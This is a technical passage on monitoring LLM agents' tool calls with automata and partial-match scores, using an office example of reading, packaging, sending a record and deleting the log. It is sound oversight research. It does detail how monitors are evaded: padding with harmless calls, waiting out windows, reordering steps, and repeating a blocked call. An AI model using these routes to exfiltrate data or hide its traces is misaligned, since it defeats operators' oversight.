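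A window on a whole sequence needs more states. Suppose r, p, s and d count only if all four fall within 20 consecutive calls. The monitor can no longer keep the first r it finds, because that r may fall out of the window while a later r begins a complete match. For each of the three partial stages (r, then r p, then r p s), it must store the age of the most recent r that could have started it. Each age has 20 possible values, counting "none", and the ages can only stay the same or rise from one stage to the next. That leaves at most 1,540 combinations, plus the alarm state, compared with five states without a window.

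Rules about exact distances need even more states. To forbid a send exactly 20 calls after any read, a monitor must track which of the last 20 calls were reads, and there are 2²⁰ possibilities, more than a million.

The definition of a window also needs care. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language whose WithinSteps condition requires one tool to follow another within k steps. The condition counts steps only from the first use of the first tool. If an agent sends two records and gives notice within k steps of the first, the condition holds even if no notice follows the second.

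No finite automaton can handle the earlier rule about saved-up approvals, each good for one sending. If a machine has n states, then two of the n + 1 traces with 0, 1, 2, …, n approvals must leave it in the same state. One of these traces has i approvals and the other has j, with i smaller than j. After j sendings are added to each, the machine is again in the same state for both, but only the trace with i approvals has broken the rule, so the machine must misjudge one of them.

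The designer can cap the number of saved approvals at c, which takes c + 2 states, or keep the count outside the automaton. Xiao and colleagues use outside counters, which ordinary code updates at each call. The automaton receives only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the agent has made at most five refunds.

LTL cannot express some rules that an automaton can. Suppose one call toggles an outgoing filter. A monitor that forbids sending while the filter is off needs three states, but no LTL formula over these symbols expresses the rule, because it depends on whether the number of toggles is odd or even. The designer must either draw the automaton directly or give switching on and switching off different symbols.

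### What stopping a run can enforce

A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix. Both φ₁ and φ₂ are safety properties, since a particular call breaks each one. A monitor can enforce a safety property by halting the run at the first call that would violate it. Xiao and colleagues take this basic principle of enforcement from a 2000 paper by Fred Schneider.

Stopping the agent cannot enforce any other kind of rule exactly. Suppose a trace breaks a rule but has no bad prefix. At every point in that trace, the agent could still have gone on to comply, so a monitor that stopped it there would also stop runs that were going to comply. If the monitor never stops the agent, it allows the violation. With G(s → F n), stopping the agent after a send also guarantees that no notice follows.

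Elkoussy and Perez use a looser test, under which a rule is enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix. For example, their rule BranchCalled requires the agent to use one tool and never use another. A monitor can block the forbidden tool, but an agent can still break the rule by never using the required one, which produces no bad prefix. "Enforceable" in this sense means only that a monitor can prevent some violations. They check rules with no bad prefix on the finished trace.

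### Rules of this kind in agent systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 apply rules to tool calls, but few build an automaton. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules made of a trigger, a check and a response. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses a logic solver to check compliance. *MENTOR* starts from a company's written manual.

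| System | What people write | What the system builds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A trigger, conditions written as Python functions, and a response | No automaton; the conditions run as code | Before an action, after its result, or at the end of the task |
| Agent-C | Rules such as "that call before this one", with conditions on arguments and stored data | A formula in first-order logic | While the model produces a call, before it runs |
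| AgentLTL | Temporal formulas with weights | No automaton; a program evaluates the formulas on the trace | Before each call, and on the finished trace |
| ContrAgent | Formulas, or plain-language policies that a language model translates | One monitor per formula, stored as the formula still to satisfy | Before each call, or on a finished trace |
| MENTOR | A manual in ordinary language | LTL formulas drafted by a language model, then a finite graph | Before each call, and when the agent tries to finish |

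AgentSpec has no temporal operators, so a rule about order has to be programmed into its conditions, which can use the agent's history. In the main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 25 rules for the 25 kinds of risk in RedCode-Exec, a benchmark for agents that write and run code, and gave the agent 30 risky instructions of each kind. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules caught 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. Excluding those categories raises the figure to 91%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs and let 58 through as harmless.

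The code test had no harmless instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the rules fire on benign ones. The rules were also based on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. A second test, with a robot agent, included safe tasks. The rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code. One of o1's rules for the robot banned pouring altogether, which would also keep the robot from watering a plant.

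Agent-C checks for bad prefixes without an automaton. It gives a solver the trace so far, the proposed call and the rules, and the solver searches for a way to finish the trace without breaking the rules. If none exists, Agent-C rejects the call and the model tries again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the call and keep the rest, but a model accessed through a company's API has to generate the whole call again.

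The language is awkward for longer sequences. Kamath and colleagues suggest expressing "r, then p, then s" as three pairs: r before p, p before s, and r before s. The trace p r s p contains all three pairs but never r, p, s in order, so a rule that forbade the three pairs together would raise a false alarm on it. The nested formula φ₁ avoids this error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They added 34 tasks in which the user wants something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks and 70% of the airline ones, and it carried out the forbidden goal in 29% of the added retail tasks. With Agent-C, compliance was 100% and no forbidden goal succeeded. A correct solver should produce perfect compliance when the test uses the same policies as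 the guard, so the share of tasks completed within the policy is more informative. That share rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. The researchers had to add a tool that records the user's consent in the trace, because some rules could not be checked without it.

Blocking did not always help in the test of AgentLTL. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models artificial procedures with arithmetic tools, generated the rules from a correct solution to each task, and ran each model 360 times per setting. In one setting, the system blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. The average compliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose for five models and fell slightly for the other two, which had started high. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87. In a stricter setting, which ended the run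 after repeated violations, three of the seven models scored lower than with no blocking at all. The milder setting is useful for correcting mistakes, but an agent can still make a forbidden call by repeating it.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures from seven fields, with 40 tasks in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone completed 91% of the permitted tasks but refrained from only 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it refrained from 98% of the forbidden tasks and still completed 90% of the permitted ones. When a second language model judged every call instead, the agent also refrained from 98% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 24% of the permitted ones. SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit structure of conditions, which makes the rules much easier to write than they would be from an ordinary policy document.

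MENTOR uses one language model to translate the manual into LTL and separate limits on arguments, a second to write and label test traces, and a third to settle disagreements. A program then turns the formulas into a graph in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. The graph marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable. Stopping the agent cannot enforce duties such as G(s → F n), so MENTOR doesn't let the agent finish while such a duty is unmet. On its main benchmark, it drops this restriction after 25 calls.

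That benchmark, MANTRA, covers four fields with 43 to 57 tasks each. A task counts only if the agent completes it correctly in all five runs. With MENTOR, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rose in every field, from a range of 21% to 62% to a range of 40% to 77%. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 improved by 3 to 14 percentage points. These gains come from advice as well as blocking, so they do not measure the monitor alone. Using weaker models to translate the rules lowered compliance. Even translated rules that agree with all the test traces may leave out a requirement of the manual, in which case the monitor would exactly enforce the wrong rule.

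## Scoring a partial match

An exact monitor raises an alarm only at the last step of the forbidden sequence, and one missing or mislabelled step can prevent the alarm. A partial-match score measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the sequence a trace already contains. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that the operator picks. This can catch incomplete and mislabelled sequences, but it can also cause false alarms, because harmless runs contain parts of forbidden sequences too.

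### Three ways to count progress

Let the forbidden sequence be x₁ x₂ … x_m, and let τ be the trace so far. The prefix-depth score counts the steps matched in order from the first step on:

depth(τ) = k / m,

where k is the largest number for which x₁, …, x_k occur in τ in that order, with any other calls in between. In the office machine, k is simply the number of the current state.

The distance score starts from the automaton instead of the sequence. Let δ(q) be the smallest number of calls that lead from state q to the alarm state. If the machine started in q₀ and is now in q, then

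progress(τ) = 1 − δ(q) / δ(q₀).

A program can compute δ for every state before deployment by searching backwards from the alarm state. In the office machine, state i is 4 − i calls from the alarm, so the distance score equals prefix depth. The two differ when the machine has shortcuts. Suppose the office adds an upload tool, u, that packages and sends a record in one call, and the operator also forbids the sequence r, u, d. The shortest route to the alarm is now three calls. Reading a record raises the score to 1/3. Packaging the record leaves the score there because the agent is still two calls from the alarm, and sending it raises the score to 2/3.

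The distance score works for any rule with an alarm state, but it does not always warn before a violation. A single call can break the rule against sending before an approval, so the score jumps from 0 to 1. After an approval, no path leads to the alarm and δ is infinite, so the designer has to set the score to 0. If each send needs a fresh approval, an approval moves the agent from one send away from a violation to two, and the formula gives 1 − 2/1 = −1. The designer has to set negative scores to 0 as well.

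The alignment score allows steps to be missing anywhere:

align(τ) = LCS(τ, x₁ … x_m) / m.

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of steps that appears in order in both the trace and the pattern, with gaps allowed in either. Alignment is never lower than prefix depth, because the steps counted in prefix depth form a common subsequence.

### A tie that no threshold breaks

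The table gives both scores for five runs of the office agent.

| Trace | What the agent did | Harmful? | Prefix depth | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r p s | Packaged a report and mailed it to a client | No | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| o p s d | Leaked a record and deleted the log; the mapping mislabelled the read as o | Yes | 0 | 3/4 |
| r s d | Pasted a record into an email and deleted the log | Yes | 1/4 | 3/4 |
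| r p d s | Leaked a record, but deleted the log before sending | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| p s o | Packaged and mailed a brochure | No | 0 | 1/2 |

Prefix depth scores the client's report far higher than the leak with the mislabelled first step. The operator can catch that leak only by setting the threshold to 0, which raises an alarm on every run. Alignment scores the leak 3/4, because the leak still matches p, s and d. But alignment gives the client's report the same score, so a threshold of 3/4 or lower raises an alarm on both runs, and a higher threshold raises an alarm on neither.

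Unequal weights can break this tie. If deleting the log counts double, the run that mails the report scores 3/5 and all three harmful runs score 4/5. However, an agent that mails the brochure and then clears an old log produces p s d, which also scores 4/5. An agent that leaks a record but leaves the log alone produces r p s, the same sequence as the agent that mails the report, so no score computed from these symbols can separate the two runs.

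### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton is a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers that it combines into a score. Here the numbers are costs. The machine may have several possible moves for the same call, so the monitor keeps a number for each state: the cheapest cost of reaching that state with the calls so far. If c(q, a, q′) is the cost of moving from q to q′ on symbol a, the update after the t-th call, a_t, is

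V_t(q′) = min over q of [V_{t−1}(q) + c(q, a_t, q′)].

An impossible transition has weight ∞. For a forbidden sequence of m steps, the states are numbered 0 to m, and four weights determine what the automaton measures.

| Measure | Staying in a state | Advancing on the right symbol | Advancing on a wrong symbol | Skipping a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix depth | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
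| Relabelling distance | 0 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| Edit distance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For prefix depth, the score is the highest state with penalty 0, divided by m. For the other measures, V_t(m) is the lowest total penalty of any path through the whole sequence. With the alignment penalties, this total is the number of steps outside the longest common subsequence, so the alignment score is 1 − V_t(m)/m.

Skipping a step uses up no call, so the machine has to combine skips with its other moves. With the alignment weights, moving from state i to a later state j on symbol a has weight j − i, or j − i − 1 if a is among the steps x_{i+1}, …, x_j. Before the first call, V₀(i) = i, because reaching state i means skipping i steps. On the trace o p s d, the values of V change as follows.

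| After call | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| s | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

A machine with n states stores n numbers and needs at most n² additions and comparisons per call. A single sequence needs fewer, because each state j has only three candidates for its new cost: its old cost, the new cost of state j − 1 plus 1, and, if the call matches x_j, the old cost of state j − 1. The office pattern therefore stores five numbers and needs about a dozen comparisons per call, however long the trace is.

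An ordinary DFA can also compute the alignment score if it has one state for each possible list of costs and a score attached to each state. The cost either stays the same or rises by 1 from each state of the weighted automaton to the next, so a four-step pattern allows only 2⁴ = 16 lists. For a ten-step pattern, the DFA would need 1,024 states, while the weighted automaton stores 11 numbers.

### Edit distance to a pattern

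The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. In the weighted automaton, its only difference from alignment is that staying in a state adds 1 to the distance, so every surplus call counts. The sequences r p s and o p s d still tie, because each is one edit away from r p s d.

Edit distance over a whole run mostly measures the run's length. A run of 50 calls that contains a complete four-call forbidden sequence has a distance of 46, one for each surplus call. To find a pattern inside a long run, a designer can compute the distance without counting the calls before the first matched step or after the last one.

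Elkoussy and Perez train agents using a weighted edit distance that adds 1 for each missing or surplus call, 1 for each wrong tool and 0.5 for each right tool with wrong arguments. A run at distance d from the correct trace gets a reward of e^(−d), so a run with one unnecessary call and one call with wrong arguments gets e^(−1.5), about 0.22. A monitor can also use the 0.5 weight to give partial credit for a nearly correct symbol.

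Companies have long compared logs with a model in this way to check whether staff and software follow a prescribed process. This is called conformance checking, and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignments as its state-of-the-art technique. An alignment pairs the activities in the log with those in the model and adds a penalty for inserted and missing ones, as *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) explains. The fitness of a trace is 1 minus the total penalty divided by the largest possible penalty.

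Fitness would be a poor score for a forbidden sequence because it can rank a harmless run above a harmful one. Suppose each inserted or missing step adds a penalty of 1, and the worst case counts every call as inserted and every pattern step as missing. The harmless r p s is missing one step, so its fitness is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The harmful o p s d has one inserted and one missing step, so its fitness is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Penalizing extra calls makes sense when the model describes the whole job, but an agent that leaks a record usually does other work in the same run.

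### Long runs, windows and decay

Prefix depth and alignment never fall during a run, so long runs tend to score high even when nothing is wrong. Suppose each of r, p, s and d has a 5% chance of occurring at every call, independently of earlier calls. The wait for each next step averages 1/0.05 = 20 calls, so the full sequence appears by chance after 4 × 20 = 80 calls on average. It has appeared in 57% of such runs by call 80 and in 99% by call 200. On average, prefix depth reaches 3/4 after 60 calls, and alignment reaches 3/4 after about 36. Real calls are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show why a threshold that works for short tasks can fail on long ones.

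One remedy is to score only a window of the most recent calls. The chance of an accidental full sequence in any one stretch of 20 calls is about 1.6%, although a long run contains many such stretches. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose a window of 10 calls because the attacks in the literature span four to seven. A window can also be measured in time. In ClawSentry's benchmark settings, Wang and colleagues discard high-risk events from this part of the score after 300 seconds.

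A window misses any sequence longer than the window. An agent that reads a record, makes a dozen routine calls and then sends the record escapes a 10-call window, and one that waits six minutes between the read and the send escapes a 300-second window. Narayan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot find out the window's length. Keeping the length secret helps against deliberate padding, but an agent on a long assignment may spread the steps out without trying to hide anything.

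Gap penalties lower the score gradually as the matched steps get farther apart. The machine adds a small penalty g for each call between the first and last matched steps. With g = 0.05, twenty such calls add the same penalty as one missing step. Suppose an agent reads a record, makes 40 other calls, and then packages the record, sends it and deletes the log. Keeping the read in the match would add a penalty of 40 × 0.05 = 2. Treating the read as missing gives a lower penalty of 1, so the complete sequence scores 3/4, the same as the client's report. Gap penalties thus underrate slow sequences, and an agent can lower its score by adding harmless calls.

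With decay, the monitor multiplies each matched step's credit by a factor λ at every later call. With λ = 0.95, the credit halves in about 14 calls. Even four matching calls in a row score only (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³)/4, or 0.93, and 14 calls later the score is down to 0.45, although the record is still outside the office. Keeping the highest score so far prevents this drop from cancelling the alarm. It doesn't help if the agent read the record long before sending it. The record may still be in the agent's conversation, as easy to send as before, but the read has lost most of its credit by then.

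### Graded verdicts in runtime verification

Researchers in runtime verification have refined the verdict "undecided" in several ways, but most of these refinements do not measure how close a trace is to an alarm. In the four-valued logic of Bauer and colleagues, an undecided trace is "presumably false" if a duty is still open and "presumably true" otherwise. The office rule φ₁ imposes no duties, so every trace short of the alarm is "presumably true", whether the agent has matched three steps or none.

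Robust LTL (rLTL) grades how badly a run breaks a rule. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, represents this grade with four bits. For the rule that a drone is always stable, the bits record whether it is stable at every position, at all but finitely many, at infinitely many, and at least once. The monitor sets each bit to 0, 1 or ?, where ? means that the value still depends on the rest of the run. A drone that is unstable during take-off and then becomes stable gets 0??1.

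The grades give partial information about rules on which an ordinary monitor never reaches a verdict. Bauer and colleagues found that 44% of the formulas in one of their experiments could not be monitored, but Mascle and colleagues could monitor them all. But the grades are of little use for forbidden sequences. If the rule is "never send", a run that starts with a harmless call and then sends a file gets 0??1 however many files the agent sends. φ₁ gets no grades, because a formula that begins with "not" gets the same value in all four bits. The verdict for φ₁ is ???? until the alarm and 0000 after it.

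The closest precedent for the distance score is the counting semantics of Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*. It gives each formula two numbers: the fewest steps needed to establish that the trace satisfies it, and the fewest needed to establish that the trace violates it. The office rule needs rewriting first. In this semantics, several statements can be true at the same position, so one future call could count as r, p, s and d at once. Writing the rule as

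¬F(r ∧ XF(p ∧ XF(s ∧ XF d)))

forces the steps into separate calls. The number of further calls needed for a violation then falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1 as the agent completes the steps.

Bartocci and colleagues also use the counts to predict how a trace will continue. In their example, the rule is that every request should eventually get a grant, and earlier grants came after two steps. If a new request arrives just as the trace ends, the verdict is "presumably true". If the request has already waited longer than any earlier one, it is "presumably false". They acknowledge that the verdict depends on how the rule is written. On one trace, two of three equivalent formulas came out "presumably false" and the third "presumably true".

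Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues avoid this problem in *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (2018) by computing a distance on the automaton. They tested two ways of writing the requirement that a value lie between −30 and 30. Their method gave 30 for both, while the older tool S-TaLiRo gave 30 for one and 0 for the other. However, the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

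The paper's method uses a general form of the update for V_t, in which other operations can replace "min" and "+". With "min" and "+", deviations from the rule add up over the trace. With "min" and "max", the result is the largest single deviation on the best path. With logical "and" and "or", the result is yes or no. The paper applies the method to signals such as a car's speed.

Their distance compares only traces of equal length, and they leave edit distance for future work. Applied to symbols, their distance is the relabelling distance in the table above, which counts the calls whose labels would have to change to complete the forbidden sequence. It suits an office where the mapping sometimes gives a call the wrong symbol. But a trace of fewer than four calls has an infinite distance, because no relabelling can make it contain four steps.

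The next table compares the methods on four traces of equal length.

| Method | o o o o | r p s o | o p s d | r p s d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts | undecided | undecided | undecided | violated |
| Four-valued LTL | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | false |
| Robust LTL | ???? | ???? | ???? | 0000 |
| Further calls to a violation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Relabelling distance | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

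Only the last two rows score r p s o differently from a run in which nothing has happened, and their scores for the mislabelled leak differ.

*Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) treats a verdict as a numerical estimate that can improve as the trace grows, and studies how much precision a monitor gains from more memory. For example, a finite-state machine that measures a server's longest response time can count only up to some limit, and an extra state raises that limit. The office scores show a similar trade-off. Prefix depth needs five states and alignment needs 16. Prefix depth never exceeds alignment, so it can serve as a lower estimate of it. The estimate can be far off, as with the leak that scores 0 on prefix depth and 3/4 on alignment.

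### Why a score is not a probability of harm

A prefix depth of 3/4 means that the first three of four steps have occurred in order. A distance score of 3/4 means that a quarter of the original shortest path to the alarm remains, and an alignment score of 3/4 means that one step is missing. None of these scores depends on how often runs with that score are harmful. If an office mails reports to clients all day, nearly every run with a score of 3/4 may be harmless.

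Turning a score into a probability requires runs with known outcomes, and the result still depends on how rare attacks are. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a model learned from recorded runs to estimate the probability that an agent stays safe. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines scores for single steps into a raw score for the run, then uses conformal risk control to calibrate the threshold for accepting the run. This method uses past runs with known outcomes to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a set level. The guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the past ones.

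A partial-match score does not measure severity either. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action in a run from level 0, where the agent does only what the user asked, to level 6, where it sends content outside and then deletes the record of the message. Those two actions are much like the last two steps of the office sequence. Sending the attacker's content to an outside address is already level 4, so an agent that stops there has done serious damage without completing the sequence.

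A fixed score can easily be mistaken for a probability, as the earlier *AgentTrust* paper illustrates. Its system assigns a confidence of 0.97 to any result in which it detects a multi-step attack. The paper says its author calibrated the confidence values on a benchmark of 300 scenarios. But that benchmark tests one action at a time, so it contains no multi-step attacks and gives no evidence that 97% of such alerts are right.

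### Tests on agent logs

Similar scores are common in tests of whether agents use tools correctly. In those tests the reference is a good solution, so a high score is better. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the longer sequence, and also reports a prefix score that stops at the first deviation. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) applies a related formula to the words of a model's output. It divides the length of the common subsequence by the expected length and by the actual length, then takes the smaller result.

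Both formulas lower the score for extra material, which is reasonable when the agent should do or write one particular thing. But a monitor that used either formula would give a four-call leak hidden among 36 other calls a score of 4/40. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, cautions that its trace scores measure adherence to a reference, and that an agent can complete a task correctly in another way. This caution also applies to forbidden sequences.

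*Willful Disobedience* (2026) checks agent traces for forbidden sequences but gives no partial credit. A language model first extracts explicit bans, such as "never call X after Y", from the agent's instructions. A program then compares each pair of consecutive calls with these bans and scores the run 0 if it finds a forbidden pair and 100 otherwise. Because it compares only consecutive calls, it misses a violation if the agent makes a harmless call between Y and X.

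A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no published test of hand-written partial-match scores on agent logs. The closest is the test of RiskChain, the part of the *AgentTrust* system that looks for multi-step attacks. RiskChain has seven patterns of three steps each, such as reading sensitive data, encoding it and sending it out. It searches the session's history for the steps in order and raises an alert once it finds a set minimum number. If the search stops at a step it cannot find, this rule is a threshold on prefix depth. If the search moves on to the next step, it approximates alignment but can give a lower score. On the trace p s d r, for example, it would match r first, find nothing after it and score 1/4, while the alignment score is 3/4.

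Switching RiskChain off did not change the accuracy or the share of missed attacks on either of the paper's two benchmarks, which have 300 and 630 scenarios. It only made the system faster, by roughly 1.6 milliseconds per action. Both benchmarks present single actions and clear the history between them, so RiskChain never had a sequence to find, and the result is not evidence for or against partial matching.

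*ChainWatch* has not had such a test either, since it describes a system that nobody had yet built. The system would assign each call to one of six stages of an attack and warn when a session skips ahead by two or more stages. Narayan and colleagues worked through five attacks by hand, with feature values they chose for illustration. In one, an agent checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a payee and transfers money. The system would warn at the third call and block the fourth. But a customer paying a new supplier could make the same four calls, and the examples include no harmless sessions.

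Narayan and colleagues say that no existing benchmark had the labelled sessions they needed. The recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed contain sequences of calls, so someone could compute prefix depth and alignment on them, but they have no timestamps and so cannot be used to test a window or decay measured in seconds. The *AgentTrust* paper proposes a new benchmark of perhaps 50 attack chains, each with three to five actions that look harmless on their own. Those chains could be used to measure recall, but measuring the benign firing rate would also require harmless sessions of realistic length in which parts of the forbidden sequences occur during ordinary work.

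## Reordered, interleaved and split-up actions

The office agent can leak a record without setting off an alarm by reordering the four forbidden steps. In the trace r p d s, it deletes the log before sending the package, so the five-state monitor stops at 3/4 even though every call has the right symbol.

The deletion now happens before the sending, so the log entry for the sending remains. But the record has still left the office, and the entries for reading and packaging it are gone, so few operators would want to count this run as safe. The rule fails because it requires an order of actions that the harm does not depend on.

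### Which steps can change places

In the theory of concurrent programs, two actions are independent if swapping them when they are neighbours makes no relevant difference. Maarand and Uustalu (2019), in *Reordering Derivatives of Trace Closures of Regular Languages (Full Version)*, describe independence as a symmetric relation between symbols, with no symbol independent of itself. Two sequences are equivalent if repeated swaps of independent neighbours turn one into the other. Computer scientists call the set of all sequences equivalent to a given one a Mazurkiewicz trace. "Swap class" is a less confusing name, since "trace" otherwise means a single recorded sequence.

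If deleting the log is independent of packaging and of sending, then r p s d, r p d s and r d p s form one swap class. Here d can move left past s and p but not past r, because deleting the log before the read would leave the read in the log.

A standard test of independence for multithreaded programs, used by Ang and Mathur (2023) in *Predictive Monitoring against Pattern Regular Languages*, lets two operations swap if they come from different threads and do not conflict. Two memory operations conflict if they use the same location and at least one of them writes to it. This test is too strict for a single agent, which resembles a single thread because it chooses each call after receiving the earlier results. A monitor for harm needs a looser test, in which two calls are independent if swapping them would not change the right answer under the rule. By that test d and s are independent, even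 though swapping them changes what remains in the log.

*TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting abnormal agent behaviour, arranges tools in levels and treats tools on the same level as independent. This rule is easy to apply, but two tools on the same level may write to the same file, and then their order matters.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, infer the order from recorded runs instead. In their example, agents set up cloud servers. They first create a network, then a switch and a security group in either order. They authorise the group at some point after creating it, and start the servers once the switch and the authorised group are ready. Successful runs differ in order but obey the same constraints. The method can infer that two steps may be swapped only if the recorded runs show them in both orders. If every recorded attack deleted the log last,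 a rule learned this way could still miss r p d s.

The two uses also differ in which mistake is worse. When software runs a workflow, a missing ordering constraint is the dangerous error, because a step may start before the things it needs exist. In a forbidden pattern, an unnecessary constraint lets a reordered attack through, which is worse than the false alarms caused by a missing one.

### Seven states instead of five

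The repaired office rule replaces the fixed order with a partial order, so some pairs of steps can occur in either order. It requires r to come before p and d, and p to come before s. The monitor's state is the set of steps done so far, and a step counts only if all its predecessors are already in the set. Each cell gives the next state, and o never changes the state.

| Steps done | r | p | s | d |
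|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | {r} | none | none | none |
| {r} | {r} | {r, p} | {r} | {r, d} |
| {r, p} | {r, p} | {r, p} | {r, p, s} | {r, p, d} |
| {r, d} | {r, d} | {r, p, d} | {r, d} | {r, d} |
| {r, p, s} | {r, p, s} | {r, p, s} | {r, p, s} | alarm |
| {r, p, d} | {r, p, d} | {r, p, d} | alarm | {r, p, d} |
| {r, p, s, d} (alarm) | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |

On r p d s, the machine passes through {r}, {r, p} and {r, p, d} and raises the alarm at s.

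After the read, the agent has done neither p nor s, only p, or p and then s, and it has either deleted the log or not. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 states, plus the start state, for a total of seven. The fixed order needs five. With no order at all, any subset of the four steps can be a state, so the machine needs 2⁴ = 16. It would also raise an alarm on s p d r, where the agent reads the record after everything else.

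A designer could also list every order the rule covers as a separate forbidden sequence. The office rule covers only three orders, but ten steps that can occur in any order have more than 3.6 million. A machine that stores the set of completed steps needs 1,024 states for those ten steps.

Counting each step at the first opportunity never misses a match as long as the steps have different symbols. If two unordered steps share a symbol, it may be unclear which of them a call completes. The machine then has to track both possibilities, which can add states.

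The score for a partial match becomes the number of completed steps divided by four. The leak r p d s now scores 1. When the agent packages a report and mails it to a client, the sequence still scores 3/4, because its steps are in the permitted order.

### The price in false alarms

Every trace that sets off the five-state monitor also sets off the seven-state one, so switching to the seven-state monitor cannot lower recall or the benign firing rate. The additional false alarms come from harmless runs in which the deletion comes earlier than in the fixed order. Suppose an agent reads a client's file, deletes an old log to free space, then packages the file and sends it to the client's auditor. The fixed-order monitor leaves this run, r d p s, at 3/4, but the partial-order monitor raises an alarm.

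In the random office from the last section, each of the four symbols has a 5% chance of occurring at every call. The fixed sequence appears there by accident after 80 calls on average, the partial order after 65 and the unordered set after about 42. The size of the effect in a real office depends on how often its agents delete logs in the middle of other work. An operator can measure it by replaying harmless runs through both machines.

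### What a finite automaton can reorder

A monitor can also keep the rule's fixed sequence unchanged and raise an alarm if any member of the trace's swap class contains that sequence. Ang and Mathur call this predictive monitoring, and developed it to find bugs that would appear if a program's threads ran in a different order.

Their method reads the trace once. For every call in a partial match, it stores the symbols of the later calls that must stay behind it. In the earlier trace r p d s, d is independent of p, s and o. When d arrives, its stored set is {d}. The next call, s, is independent of d, so the monitor may place it in front of d and complete r p s d. If the agent reads another record between d and s, the trace becomes r p d r s. The second r depends on d and joins the set. The s depends on that r, so it also joins the set and must stay behind d, and the method raises no alarm.

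The seven-state machine does raise an alarm on r p d r s, which is better for the office because the second read does not restore the first record. Predictive monitoring checks whether the same calls could have happened in another order, which the office rule does not require.

Ang and Mathur prove that their method is exact for every forbidden sequence with gaps and for any finite collection of such sequences. Its memory use does not grow with the length of the trace. For each order in which the sequence's steps can arrive, the method keeps only the latest partial match, because fewer calls have followed it. A sequence of four different steps has at most 64 such orders, including incomplete ones.

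Rules with repetition can need unlimited memory when the order of actions does not matter. Suppose an agent must alternate between entering a letter in a register (a) and sending it (b). The permitted runs have the form (ab)\*, meaning ab repeated any number of times, and a small automaton can check this. If a and b can be swapped, any sequence with equally many a's and b's can be rearranged into abab…, and swaps never change the totals. The closure of the language, which is the set of all sequences equivalent to one of its members, is therefore every sequence with equally many a's and b's. No finite automaton can check this, because the number of registered letters not yet sent has no upper limit, as with saved-up approvals.

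The same thing happens with three mutually independent symbols, and then even a machine with a stack for extra memory cannot recognize the closure. *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring* (2026) gives another simple regular language whose closure such a machine cannot recognize, and the difficulty remains for any sound notion of reordering that includes these swaps.

Edward Ochmański found, as Maarand and Uustalu explain, that a closure is regular exactly when it is also the closure of some expression in which every repeated block consists of connected sequences. A sequence is connected if chains of dependent symbols link all its calls. The block ab is not connected, because a and b are independent, and no other expression with the same closure as (ab)\* meets the condition, so that closure is not regular. A forbidden sequence such as Σ\* r Σ\* p Σ\* s Σ\* d Σ\* repeats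 only single symbols, which are always connected. The closures of such rules are therefore regular whichever actions the designer declares independent.

*State Complexity Bounds for the Commutative Closure of Group Languages* (2020) shows that when all symbols can change places, the closure also stays regular if the original automaton never sends two different states to the same state on the same symbol. An on-off switch meets this condition because each use swaps its two states. The alarm monitors here do not, because the same symbol can send both the alarm state and another state to the alarm state.

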